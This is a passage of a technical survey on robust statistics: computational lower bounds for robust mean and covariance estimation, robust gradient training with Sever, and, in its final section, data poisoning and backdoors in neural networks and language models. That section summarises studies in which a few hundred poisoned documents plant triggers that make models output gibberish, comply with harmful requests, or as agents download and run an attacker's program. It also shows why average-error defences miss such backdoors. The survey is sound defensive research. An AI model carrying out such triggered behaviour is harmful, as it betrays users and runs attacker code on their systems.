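Nobody can yet prove that these gaps are real, since a proof would also settle whether P equals NP. Hopkins and Li (2019), in *How Hard is Robust Mean Estimation?*, distinguish three kinds of partial evidence. Researchers can show that a fast algorithm for the estimation problem would also solve a problem believed to be hard in the worst case, show that it would solve one believed to be hard on random inputs, or prove that a whole class of algorithms fails.

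### Algorithms that see only averages

A statistical query algorithm learns about the data only by querying an oracle, without seeing individual points. In each query, it submits a function f that gives each possible point a value between −1 and 1, and the oracle estimates the average of f over the corrupted distribution. The oracle may return any value within a tolerance τ of the true average, including the least helpful one. An average over n data points has an error of about 1/√n, so answering a query takes about 1/τ² points. A lower bound in this model is a bound on how many queries an algorithm must make, or on how small their tolerance must be.

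The filter fits this model. It can get the mean and covariance by querying averages of coordinates and of their products, and it can account for deletions by setting f to zero at the deleted points. The model also covers tensor methods, local search and many other standard techniques, as Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2016) note in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*. They prove their lower bounds without relying on unproved assumptions.

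The statistical query model doesn't cover algorithms that use exact relations between individual points. Suppose each data point is a string of d random bits, with a label that says whether the number of ones in a secret set of positions is odd. Each point then gives a linear equation for the secret set, and Gaussian elimination can find the set from slightly more than d equations. A statistical query algorithm needs exponentially many queries, because the labels from any two candidate sets agree exactly half the time. But Gaussian elimination fails when a few labels are false, so this limitation of the model is less of a concern for corrupted data.

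### Hiding one direction

Most of the lower bounds use the same construction, which hides a direction v in otherwise Gaussian data. The data follow a one-dimensional distribution A along v and a standard Gaussian in all perpendicular directions. Non-Gaussian component analysis is the problem of finding v.

If A has mean 1, the sample mean points along v. If A has mean 0 and variance 2, v is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix. But if A matches the standard Gaussian in its first m moments (the averages of x, x², ..., xᵐ), an algorithm that compares moments must go up to order m + 1, and there are about d^(m+1) moments of that order.

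Guessing directions doesn't help either. Two random directions typically have an inner product of about 1/√d, which is 0.01 for d = 10,000. If a guess has inner product t with v, a point's position along the guess is t times its position along v, plus √(1 − t²) times an independent standard Gaussian. Suppose A matches the Gaussian's first three moments but has a fourth moment of 4 instead of 3. The fourth moment along the guess is then 3 + t⁴, which is 3.00000001 for t = 0.01.

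Diakonikolas and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let G be the standard Gaussian density, in one or d dimensions as needed, and P_v the density of the data when the hidden direction is v. For two directions v and v′,

|∫ P_v P_v′/G − 1| ≤ |v·v′|^(m+1) χ², where χ² = ∫ (A − G)²/G.

The left side measures how much the two densities deviate from the Gaussian in the same way. It is tiny when v and v′ are nearly perpendicular, and a high-dimensional space contains exponentially many directions that are nearly perpendicular to each other.

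The oracle can answer as if the data were purely Gaussian whenever the tolerance allows it, so a query rules out only directions for which the true average differs from the Gaussian one by more than τ. If the left side is at most γ for every pair, there are at most about χ²/(τ² − γ) such directions. With d = 10,000, m = 3, χ² = 1 and inner products of 0.01, γ is 10⁻⁸. A query with tolerance 0.0002 then rules out at most about 33 million directions, while the total number of directions is exponential in a power of d. The argument fails once τ drops below 0.0001, but answering such a query takes more than d², or 100 million, points.

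In general, a statistical query algorithm must make either exponentially many queries or queries that take about d^((m+1)/2) points to answer. If A is clearly non-Gaussian, a method that tries every direction needs only about d points.

### How outliers cancel moments

An adversary can create a hidden direction by choosing outliers that cancel the moments an algorithm would otherwise use.

Suppose the inliers have mean 0.2 along a direction v with s nonzero coordinates, and 5% of the data are outliers centred at −3.8 along v. The overall mean is then 0.95 × 0.2 − 0.05 × 3.8 = 0. The sample mean would reveal the nonzero coordinates in clean data, but here the lowest moment that reveals v is the variance, which is 1.76 along v. With s = 10, the excess variance of 0.76 adds 0.076 to each of 100 entries of the covariance matrix. The amount added to each entry is proportional to 1/s, while the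 entry's sampling error is about 1/√n, so an algorithm that examines the entries needs about s² points.

Diakonikolas and colleagues prove a lower bound for statistical query algorithms that estimate a mean of length 1 with at most s nonzero coordinates. For any small constant c, estimating the mean to within ½ requires either more than polynomially many queries or queries that each need about s^(2−3c) points, which is close to s² when c is near zero.

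In covariance estimation, the adversary can make the first three moments along a direction v match those of a standard Gaussian. Suppose the inliers have variance 0.2 along v, and the outliers form two equal groups centred at 3.9 and −3.9, each with variance 1. If 5% of the data are outliers, the overall variance is 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × (1 + 3.9²) ≈ 1. The mean and third moment are zero by symmetry, so the fourth moment is the first to differ from the Gaussian's. With m = 3, the general bound is about d² points, and the exact theorem gives a power of d arbitrarily close to 2 when ε is of order 1/log d.

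When the covariance is unknown, the same kind of cancellation can hide a shift in the mean, as in the earlier example where outliers raised an unusually small variance to a normal level. According to Oliveira and colleagues, statistical query bounds suggest that no efficient algorithm of this class can improve on an error of order √ε with substantially fewer than d² points, even if higher moments are bounded. Linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of the coordinates, has a similar barrier. *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* describes a construction in which the first three moments along v match a Gaussian's and the mixture's proportions depend on the number to be predicted.

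Hidden directions can also make a problem hard without any corruption. A row of k thin, parallel Gaussians can match 2k − 1 moments of a single wide Gaussian. Diakonikolas and colleagues use this to show that learning general mixtures of k Gaussians takes statistical query algorithms time that grows as d to a power proportional to k. For this family of mixtures, about k log d points contain enough information to learn the mixture. Corruption is therefore not the only reason for the large exponents in algorithms for robust mixture learning.

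### Why deletion matters for the Gaussian mean

A shift in a Gaussian's mean is harder to hide when the covariance is known. Diakonikolas and colleagues start with a Gaussian centred at ε and use a polynomial to alter its central part, removing probability in some places and adding it in others. The altered distribution differs from the original by much less than ε in total variation distance, yet it matches about log^(1/4)(1/ε) moments of a Gaussian centred at 0.

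Any algorithm of this class that reaches an error of order ε therefore takes time at least d to a power of order log^(1/4)(1/ε). For a fixed ε this is polynomial in d, but the exponent grows as ε shrinks, so no single polynomial in d and 1/ε is enough. Even replacing the √log(1/ε) factor in the error with a smaller power of the logarithm takes super-polynomial time. There is also an algorithm that reaches order ε with an exponent of order √log(1/ε), so the lower bound cannot be raised much further. At ε = 0.01, the two exponents are only 1.5 and 2.1, up to unknown constants, and the more accurate algorithm would reduce the error by a factor of about 2.1, so this gap matters more for theory than for practice.

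The gap disappears under Huber contamination, where the adversary can only add points. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) introduced the fast algorithm mentioned earlier, which reaches an error of order ε in this setting. For small ε, the error can be brought close to √2 times a lower bound that applies to all estimators. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2023) reduced the running time to almost linear, with about d/ε² points.

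These algorithms work because an adversary who cannot delete points cannot lower the variance of the genuine points. Any shift in the mean therefore adds variance, and if the variance is at most 1 + O(ε) in every direction, the shift is at most of order ε. The ordinary filter cannot get the variance this low, because along a single direction, moderately distant outliers look like genuine points in the tail. At ε = 0.01, for example, 1% of genuine points are more than 2.6 standard deviations from the mean along any given direction. An outlier that is 2.6 standard deviations away in each of ten perpendicular directions is easier to distinguish, because only about one genuine point in eight billion is as far from the mean when all ten directions are combined. The 2017 algorithm therefore filters along many directions at once.

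Deletion breaks this argument, because an adversary can remove genuine points from the tails and then add outliers until the variance looks normal again.

Letting the adversary see the sample makes no such difference. The 2017 algorithm works even when the adversary inspects the inliers before adding outliers, and the lower bound holds even for contamination in total variation distance, where the adversary acts without seeing the sample.

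The hardness bounds for sparse means and for covariance within a factor of 2 also hold under Huber contamination. *Robust Sparse Estimation for Gaussians with Optimal Error under Huber Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2024) achieves an error of order ε for sparse means, but still uses about s²/ε² points. Estimation is also hard when ε is unknown. In their work on confidence sets, Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that a diameter of 1/√m requires either exponentially many queries or queries whose tolerance is d to a power of order −m. Their fast algorithm matches this bound, with a number of points and a running time that are both d to a power of order m, so halving the diameter quadruples the exponent.

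### Bounded moments and small-set expansion

With more than d² points, higher moments may help even if the covariance is unknown, but the known fast algorithms need short proofs of the moment bounds to reach the optimal error. Statistical query bounds cannot explain this requirement because the model counts only the queries, not the time spent processing the answers. Hopkins and Li point out that a simple algorithm reaches the optimal error with polynomially many queries of moderate tolerance, then spends exponential time processing the answers.

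They instead relate the problem to small-set expansion in graphs. The expansion of a set of vertices is the chance that one random step from a random member leaves the set. Suppose everyone in a network of a million people has 100 friends. A group of 1,000 whose members each have 99 friends inside the group has expansion 0.01, while a random group of that size has expansion of about 0.999. Prasad Raghavendra and David Steurer proposed the small-set expansion hypothesis, which is that it is NP-hard to tell a graph with a small set of very low expansion from one in which every set of that size has expansion close to 1.

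The eigenvectors of the graph's random walk map each vertex to a point, scaled so that the variance is 1 in every direction. If a set containing a share δ of the vertices has low expansion, its points cluster together at a distance of about 1/√δ from the origin. In the direction of the cluster, they contribute about 1 to the variance but about 1/δ to the fourth moment. For the group of 1,000 people, δ is 0.001, so the distance is about 32 and the contribution to the fourth moment is about 1,000. If every small set expands well, the fourth moments stay bounded. An algorithm that checks fourth moments can therefore detect small sets with low expansion.

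Hopkins and Li show that the check remains hard even if the alternative is a dataset whose first 100 moments (or any other fixed number) are as small as a sub-Gaussian's. This does not contradict the 2024 proof that sub-Gaussian distributions have easily checked moment bounds, because that proof requires sub-Gaussian bounds on moments of every order. Hopkins and Li also prove that checking resilience is hard.

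If the hypothesis is true, these results apply to every polynomial-time algorithm, but they concern checking the data, which an estimator of the mean might not need to do. A further theorem covers estimation itself for data known only to be resilient. In that case, a fast estimator with an error well below √ε would refute a stronger hypothesis, in which the set with low expansion is unique. Hopkins and Li call this stronger hypothesis nonstandard, though they know of no technique that could refute it. All of these results hold even under Huber contamination.

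### Evidence from random problems

The planted clique problem is to find a group of vertices that have all been linked to each other in an otherwise random graph, where each pair is linked with probability ½. In a graph with a million vertices, an exhaustive search can find a hidden group of slightly more than 40, but the known fast algorithms need a group of about 1,000. Matthew Brennan and Guy Bresler showed in 2020 that a fast algorithm for robust sparse means using far fewer than s² points could be used to solve variants of this problem in which the searcher has some information about where the group is. Like the result on small-set expansion, this covers all fast algorithms, but it depends on an unproved assumption about a random problem.

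Low-degree lower bounds rule out another class of algorithms. A low-degree test computes a polynomial in the data's coordinates and checks whether its average differs between two hypotheses by more than its typical fluctuation. Polynomials of degree about log d can approximate a top eigenvalue, so if all polynomials of slightly higher degree fail, methods based on eigenvalues should fail too. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) calls this criterion remarkably predictive for random problems without algebraic structure, but notes that no formal conjecture states exactly when low-degree failure implies that a problem is hard.

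For the Gaussian mean, low-degree evidence adds little independent support, because researchers derive it from the statistical query bound through a general theorem relating the two classes of algorithms. *PTF Testing Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (2025) proves lower bounds against a broader class of tests for the hidden-direction problem. These tests can compare a polynomial with any threshold, so they can succeed even when rare large values make the polynomial's variance huge.

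Sum-of-squares programs need their own lower bounds because they are the strongest general tool in the field. In 2024 researchers proved for the hidden-direction problem that sum-of-squares programs, up to a degree that grows slowly with d, cannot rule out a hidden direction even in purely Gaussian data when given substantially fewer than d^((m+1)/2) points. This matches the lower bound for statistical query algorithms, a class that includes many of the best known robust algorithms.

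None of these bounds rules out an algorithm of a new kind. The proof for hidden directions requires χ² to be finite, which excludes discrete distributions A. If the values of A are evenly spaced, lattice algorithms, which look for exact integer relations among the points, can find v from about d points, however many moments match. Adding a little Gaussian noise to A typically makes these algorithms fail, and the constructions above use smooth A.

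*Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (2026) gives a counterexample from robust statistics. In its construction, a fixed share of the probability lies on a line or at a single point, and the moments match exactly up to an order that grows like √(log d/log log d). Low-degree polynomials fail on this problem even though it is not computationally hard. This weakens the general inference from matching moments to hardness, but it does not overturn the bounds for means and covariances, because the construction is non-Gaussian in far more than one direction, unlike the hidden-direction construction.

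## Can a predictor be trained with the same guarantees?

A predictor is a rule that turns an input into an output, such as a formula that estimates a drug's activity from its chemical properties. Training adjusts the numbers in the rule, called parameters, until its outputs fit the data. Most training methods choose each adjustment by averaging over the data points, so an algorithm that estimates means robustly can also make training robust. The resulting error bound does not grow with the number of parameters, but it is much more informative for simple predictors than for neural networks.

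### The gradient is a mean

Linear regression predicts a response y from an input x as w·x, where w is the list of parameters. The loss on a data point is half the squared error, ½(w·x − y)². Its gradient with respect to w is x(w·x − y), the direction in which moving w increases the loss fastest. Gradient descent averages the gradients over all the data points, moves w a small step in the opposite direction, and repeats until the average is close to zero.

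An ordinary average of the gradients lets a single outlier with a large enough gradient move w anywhere. *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation* (Prasad, Suggala and colleagues, 2018) replaces the average with a robust estimate of the mean gradient, using the dimension-halving algorithm of Lai and colleagues.

The estimate is slightly wrong at every step, but these errors do not build up. Let w* be the best parameters for the clean distribution. Each step multiplies the distance between w and w* by a factor κ below 1 and adds at most a fixed error β. If κ is ½, β is 0.1 and the starting distance is 10, ten steps bring w to within about 0.21 of w*. For linear regression with unlimited data, the final error is of order √(ε log d), where the logarithm comes from the halving algorithm.

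The theorem allows less corruption when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. If the largest variance is ten times the smallest, the permitted ε is one hundredth of what it is for inputs with equal variance in every direction.

For inputs with mean zero and identity covariance, w* equals the mean of yx, so a single robust mean estimate could replace gradient descent, though it is less accurate when w* is long. If w* has length 10 and the noise in y has standard deviation 1, yx has a standard deviation of at least 10 in every direction, and a robust estimate of its mean can be off by about 10√ε. Near w*, the gradients have a standard deviation of only about 1, because the prediction already accounts for most of y.

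### Sever

A robust estimate at every step is slow, because each one requires a pass through all the data. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, uses only one or a few points per step. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, therefore apply the filter only after ordinary training has finished:

1. Train the predictor on the current data with any standard method.
2. Compute the gradient of each data point at the trained parameters, and subtract the average gradient.
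3. Score these gradients along their top eigenvector, as the filter for means does with data points.
4. If the average score is below a threshold set by the expected spread of clean gradients, return the predictor. Otherwise, delete the points that score above a random threshold and go back to step 1.

Suppose the clean data are 10,000 points in 400 dimensions with standard Gaussian inputs, w* has length 1, and the responses have almost no noise. An adversary replaces 500 random points with copies of a single point with input 19w* and response −1. At w = 0, the genuine points' gradients average −w* and each outlier's gradient is 19w*. The overall average is 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × 19 = 0 along w*, so training stops at w = 0 and the predictor returns zero for every input.

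No outlier looks suspicious by itself. Each outlier's input has length 19, while genuine inputs have length about 20. Its response is one standard deviation from the mean, and its loss is ½, the same as the average loss on genuine points. But the outliers' gradients all point the same way. Along w*, each outlier scores 19² = 361, while the genuine points score 3 on average. The filter typically deletes all 500 outliers and about 80 genuine points, and the second round of training finds w*.

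### What a small gradient guarantees

The main theorem in *Sever* assumes that, for all parameters w in the region that training searches, the clean gradients have variance at most σ² in every direction and their average is within σ√ε of the average over the whole clean distribution. With probability at least 9/10, Sever then returns parameters at which the clean distribution's average gradient has size at most of order σ√ε, plus any error left by the training method.

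The proof follows the analysis of the filter for means. When the filter stops, the average of the remaining gradients is within order σ√ε of the average of the clean gradients. Training has already brought the average of the remaining gradients close to zero, so the clean average must be small too.

In linear regression, a small gradient means w is close to w*. The clean gradient at w is Σ(w − w*), where Σ is the covariance of the inputs (assuming mean zero). If the inputs have variance at least m in every direction, this gradient has length at least m times the distance from w to w*. The distance is therefore at most of order σ√ε/m. This bound grows as m shrinks because inputs that hardly vary in some direction give little information about the parameter in that direction. With σ = 1, ε = 0.01 and a constant of 1, the bound is 0.1 for m = 1 and 10 for m = 0.01.

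The clean gradients also vary more when w is far from w*, which makes σ larger. Diakonikolas and colleagues solve this by running Sever several times. Each run's rough estimate limits the next run to a smaller region, where σ is lower. If the noise has variance 1 and the inputs are well spread with bounded fourth moments, the final error is of order √ε.

For other convex losses, a small gradient guarantees a loss close to the minimum, even if w is far from w*. *Sever* proves that for the hinge and logistic losses, two common choices for training a classifier, the excess loss is at most of order ε^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors, if not too many inputs lie near any one flat boundary. At ε = 0.01, ε^(1/4) is about 0.32, which is a weak guarantee, since a classifier that always returns zero has a hinge loss of 1. *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (2019) also proves that robust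 gradient estimates lead to robust regression, though not necessarily with the best possible error.

Neural networks have non-convex losses, so the theorem guarantees only a nearly stationary point, where no small change in the parameters reduces the clean loss quickly. Such a point can be a poor predictor. For example, if a network predicts y as abx and the parameters a and b are both zero, the gradient is zero on every data point, genuine or false. Sever would stop there because the gradients have no variance, and the theorem would hold, although the network returns zero for every input. Training from random starting values is unlikely to end at this point, but the theorem does not rule out this or other bad stationary points. The theorem also concerns the average gradient, so a network can satisfy it and still contain a backdoor.

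### Tests on drug and spam data

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested Sever in 2018 on two real datasets to which they had added outliers. The first was used for regression, predicting the activity of drug candidates from 410 features, with 3,084 training points. The second was a set of Enron emails, with 4,137 training points and 5,116 features. A linear classifier called a support vector machine was trained to sort these emails into spam and legitimate mail.

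The competing defences were RANSAC and methods that removed points with distant inputs, large losses or large gradients. The table gives errors on clean test data. The spam row gives Sever's worst result over all the attacks tried.

| Task | Outliers | Error without outliers | Sever | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug activity (mean squared error) | 10% | 1.23 | 1.42 | 1.51–2.33 |
| Spam (misclassified emails) | 1% | 3% | 7.3% | 13.4–20.5% |

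In the regression tests, the attack resembled the example above and was meant to force the predictor to return zero. Most of the competing defences did worse than no defence. They deleted mainly genuine points, which gave the outliers more influence.

With 3% outliers in the spam data, Sever's worst error rose to 13.5%. Some outliers were classified correctly after the first round of training, so their gradients were zero and the filter could not detect them. They did harm only after the filter had removed the others. Six of 48 attacks exploited this, and a third round of filtering reduced the error on all six to 7.4% or less.

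These results do not test the theorem directly. For the hinge loss, the theorem requires on the order of d/ε points, which is about 500,000 for the spam data with 1% outliers. For linear regression, the bound in *Sever* is on the order of d⁵/ε², or about 10¹⁵ points for the drug data. The experiments also used a simpler filter, which removed a fixed share of the points in each round. The researchers chose that share using the true ε, which a real user would not know.

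*ProFL* (2024) adapts Sever's scores for users who do not know ε. It sets a cut-off based on the scores and averages the gradients whose scores fall below it. *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (2021) uses Sever for the linear regression problems inside a reinforcement learning algorithm.

Later tests used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) introduced an attack that evaded a defence based on each point's influence on the model, but Sever greatly reduced the attack's effect. The paper suggests that an attacker might need to limit the top singular value explicitly to defeat Sever. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) tested Sever and other defences against a newer attack called Gradient Canceling. This attack was harder to defend against when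 its false points stayed within the range of the clean data, but it then reduced accuracy less.

### Corrupted responses and corrupted inputs

Many earlier methods for robust regression assume that the adversary can change only the responses. For example, the inputs may come from a reliable instrument while volunteers supply the responses. TORRENT, one of these methods, alternates between keeping the fraction 1 − ε of the points with the smallest prediction errors and refitting the predictor to them by least squares.

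If the adversary in the 400-dimensional example could change only responses, its best way to force the predictor to zero would be to corrupt the 500 points whose inputs lie farthest out along w*. It would have to change their responses to about 6 in size, with the wrong sign. The remaining genuine responses are all below 2 in size, so TORRENT would drop the false points immediately.

If the adversary can also choose the inputs, it can place the outliers at 19w*, where a response of only −1 is enough because the large input multiplies the effect of a small error. Starting from w = 0, TORRENT keeps every outlier and deletes the 500 genuine points with the largest responses. The refitted predictor is about −0.01w*, slightly worse than w = 0.

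Prasad and colleagues found the same weakness in simulations where 10% of the points had false inputs and responses. The error of TORRENT, least squares and several other methods grew with the dimension, while the error of robust gradient descent did not. Robust gradient descent also did well when only the responses were false. In one test, they covered parts of face photographs with random blocks and reconstructed each face as a weighted sum of 20 reference images. Each pixel was a data point whose response the blocks could change. The average error was 0.09 for robust gradient descent, 0.175 for TORRENT and 0.21 for least squares. The lowest possible average error was 0.05.

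A small loss is better evidence that a point is genuine when a predictor can fit the clean data exactly. *Quantile-based Loss Filtering for Outlier-Robust Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) assumes that every genuine point has a zero gradient at the solution. Its method ignores points whose loss is above a chosen quantile and takes a step using one of the remaining points, picked at random. If the step size is small enough, each step that uses a genuine point brings the parameters closer to the solution on average. The assumption fails when responses are noisy, because even the best predictor then has nonzero gradients on individual points.

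### Malicious and nasty noise

Classification researchers have their own names for adversaries. Each data point is an input with a label, such as an email marked as spam or legitimate. Under malicious noise, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1985, each point is genuine with probability 1 − η and otherwise comes from the adversary, who can choose any input and label but not which points to replace. Under nasty noise, the adversary also chooses which points to replace. This is strong contamination of labelled data, with η in place of ε, and Sever's guarantees cover it.

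An adversary who can choose which points to replace can do nearly twice as much harm as one who can't. Suppose two classifiers disagree on only one kind of email, which makes up a share q of all mail. To hide which classifier is right, the adversary must make each label appear on half the examples of that kind.

With malicious noise, a share (1 − η)q of the data consists of genuine examples of that kind, and the adversary must match them with an equal number of false ones. It can do this if q is at most η/(1 − η), or 5.3% for η = 0.05. With nasty noise, the adversary can relabel half of these examples instead, which works for any q up to 2η, or 10%. The unavoidable error in estimating a Gaussian mean is likewise larger when the adversary can remove points.

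Learning with nasty noise is at least as hard as learning with malicious noise at the same rate. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) studies how the two compare for fast algorithms, a question that had surprisingly few general results. The paper notes indirect evidence of a gap, since at least two general techniques for handling malicious noise had not been extended to nasty noise.

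### Learning from a single trajectory

The results so far assume that the clean points are independent, but many measurements come from one system followed over time. A linear dynamical system has a state of d coordinates that changes according to

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + noise,

where A is an unknown d × d matrix. Estimating A is a regression problem in which each state is the response to the previous state and the input for the next one. One false reading therefore corrupts both a response and an input. If 100 of 10,000 readings are false, they can spoil up to 200 of the pairs used in the regression.

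Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi (2026), in *RobustLDS*, prove what they believe are the first error bounds for learning such a system from a single corrupted trajectory. Their estimator gives each pair of consecutive states its own correction term and penalises the total length of these terms, which makes most of them zero. If A has k nonzero entries and the trajectory has T steps, the error in A is at most of order

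√(k/T) + √(dε),

up to logarithmic factors. This is the Frobenius error, taken over all entries of A. The first term shrinks as the trajectory gets longer, but the second does not, and unlike Sever's bound it grows with the dimension. With ten coordinates and ε = 0.01, the second term is about 0.32.

Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi think this rate is probably close to optimal for estimating A and the corruptions together, but not for estimating A alone. The theorem also requires that the system's state does not grow without limit, and that the adversary chooses which times to corrupt without seeing the trajectory. The adversary may then replace the readings at those times with any values. The paper proposes several other estimators that search for the genuine time steps directly. They worked well in simulations, but the theorem does not cover them.

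### A billion parameters

Sever's theorem requires on the order of d/ε points, where d is now the number of parameters. It needs this many because the average of n clean gradients with variance σ² in every direction is typically off by σ√(d/n), and the theorem allows an error of σ√ε. For a model with a billion parameters and ε = 0.01, this is 100 billion training examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. If each example were a document of 1,000 words, the training set would need 100 trillion words. The table of gradients that the filter examines would have 10²⁰ entries.

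The requirement could be much lower if the gradients vary mostly in a few directions. The effective rank of a covariance matrix is the sum of its variances along perpendicular directions divided by the largest variance. It equals d when all the variances are equal. Suppose the gradients have variance 1 in 1,000 directions and one millionth in each of the other billion or so. The variances then add up to about 2,000, and so does the effective rank, since the largest variance is 1. The sampling error of the average gradient depends on this sum, so 2,000/0.01 = 200,000 examples would be enough to make the average accurate. For heavy-tailed data without an adversary, Prasad and colleagues have a bound that depends on the sum of the variances and not directly on d.

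Real networks may have gradients like this. *DOME* (2025) cites several studies that found that most gradients in deep learning lie close to a low-dimensional subspace that changes slowly during training.

But the calculation covers only one setting of the parameters, while Sever's theorem requires accurate averages at every setting in the region that training searches. In the proof, the number of settings to check grows exponentially with d, which reintroduces the factor of d even when the effective rank is low. To avoid this, a proof would also have to show that training can reach only a limited set of parameters.

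A further difficulty is that ordinary training estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples. *Outlier-Robust Training of Machine Learning Models* (2025) gives this as one reason why training deep networks on data with outliers remains hard. With an effective rank of 2,000, the average of 1,000 clean gradients is off by about 1.4σ, which is 14 times the σ√ε that the theorem allows at ε = 0.01. A robust estimate from a single batch would therefore be too noisy even without outliers. Sever avoids this by filtering the gradients of the full dataset after training.

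A low effective rank reduces the number of examples needed but not the error from corruption. That error still depends on the largest variance, as it does for any mean estimate when the covariance is unknown. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that real data often have a few large singular values and many small ones, and that a version of Sever that uses this pattern would be desirable.

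## Do the guarantees protect neural networks from poisoning and backdoors?

The guarantees do not protect against backdoors. Theorems on robust training limit a model's average error on clean data, but a backdoor changes the model's behaviour only on inputs that clean data rarely or never contain. A model can therefore stay within that limit and still do what an attacker wants whenever the trigger appears. Methods from robust statistics have helped to find poisoned training data when the poisoned data stand out in a way the methods can measure. A different technique gives guarantees for individual predictions, but it greatly reduces accuracy.

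### Average error and single inputs

If an input from the clean distribution contains the trigger with probability 10⁻⁶, and the loss on any input is at most 1, then failing on every triggered input adds at most 10⁻⁶ to a model's average loss.

If one clean input in a million contains the trigger, a theorem that limits the average loss to B limits the average loss on triggered inputs only to 10⁶B. Even with B = √ε, which is better than Sever's guarantee for classifiers, this limit is below 1 only if ε is below 10⁻¹², or fewer than one corrupted point in a trillion. If the trigger never occurs in clean data, a limit on the average loss does not limit the loss on triggered inputs at all.

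This gap also appears in linear regression. In the earlier example, with 10,000 points in 400 dimensions, we can add one coordinate that is zero in every genuine input. An adversary picks 500 points, sets this coordinate to 1 in each and raises each response by 10. Least squares fits these points by giving the new coordinate a weight of 10. Predictions on clean inputs stay the same, because the coordinate is zero there, but anyone who sets it to 1 raises the prediction by 10.

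Sever, which filters gradients after training, finds nothing to remove here. The model predicts the poisoned points as accurately as the genuine ones, so their gradients are ordinary. Sever's guarantee for the parameters doesn't help either, because its error bound is divided by the smallest variance of the clean inputs in any direction, which is zero here.

Experiments on simple models show the same gap. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested logistic regression on the MNIST digits with 5% of the training data poisoned. The classifier's accuracy on clean images was 90.1%, slightly higher than without poison, but the backdoor worked on 98.6% of triggered images. Every backdoor tested had a success rate of at least 96.7%. Attacks that only flipped labels, by contrast, visibly reduced accuracy on clean images.

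Robust statistics is more useful against poison that makes a model worse in general. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how a language model's perplexity on clean text increases with the poisoned share ε. Lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better. The relative increase was roughly proportional to a non-integer power of ε. In a smooth model, the increase would be of order ε², because poison would shift the parameters by order ε and the loss near its minimum grows with the square of the shift.

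Halder and colleagues attribute the fractional power to heavy tails. Suppose the chance of a clean value above u falls like u^(−q), and training in effect cuts off values beyond a threshold τ. The cutoff changes the clean average by about τ^(−(q−1)), and poison can shift it by about ετ. When these two errors are equal, each is about ε^(1−1/q), the same rate as for estimating a mean with bounded q-th moments. Squaring this error gives a loss of order ε^(2−2/q).

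This holds when data are plentiful. If the number of parameters instead grows in proportion to the number of data points, the loss is of order ε^(q/(q+2)). For q = 4 and ε = 0.01, the earlier formula gives 0.001 and this one gives 0.046, ignoring constants. The authors present the link between their solvable model and real language models as a hypothesis, and they did not measure whether any backdoor worked.

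### Poisoned language models

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model, and much of its text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the text. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed share, which would become impractical for large models.

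They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. It failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The trigger raised the perplexity of the models' output by more than 200, and a rise of 50 is enough to indicate noticeably degraded text.

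The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens (words or pieces of words) for a model with 600 million parameters, and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion. Using these shares as ε gives √ε of about 0.006 for the smaller model and 0.0013 for the larger. An error bound this small would be excellent for a mean, but it doesn't indicate whether the backdoor works. As the clean data grow, the bound shrinks and the backdoor works as well as before. This is because learning to react to a trigger seems to depend on how many examples of it the model has seen, and not on their share of the data, as an average does.

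Souly and colleagues found the same pattern for other behaviours. In one experiment, they continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. In others, they fine-tuned two finished models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, by training them further on a smaller dataset. The backdoor made these models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data for Llama from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack.

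The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in later experiments with a different attack, though the threshold was higher. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 attempts to plant a backdoor in a 4-billion-parameter model during fine-tuning. The backdoor affected tool calls, the commands a model uses to operate other software. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a success rate of 90%, even when those examples made up almost half the data. Success became common from about 1,000 examples. The figure of 250 therefore does not apply to every attack, and the number needed probably depends on the behaviour and the stage of training.

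Souly and colleagues found that further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, but they did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor survives such training. They pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, of which at most 0.1% were poisoned, and then used only clean data to train them as agents that run commands on a user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice.

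The table shows how often the attack worked at the 0.1% poisoning level with the more effective kind of poison. The attack counts as successful on a test prompt if the agent issued the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts.

| Parameters | Trigger: an ordinary-looking file path | Trigger: a rare string of symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
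| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without a trigger, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts. On standard tests after pretraining, the poisoned models with 4 billion parameters scored 58.5% on average and the clean model 58.3%, so these tests did not reveal the backdoor. The file paths are a particular concern because a user's own request can contain them, in which case the attacker doesn't need to plant anything once the agent is in use.

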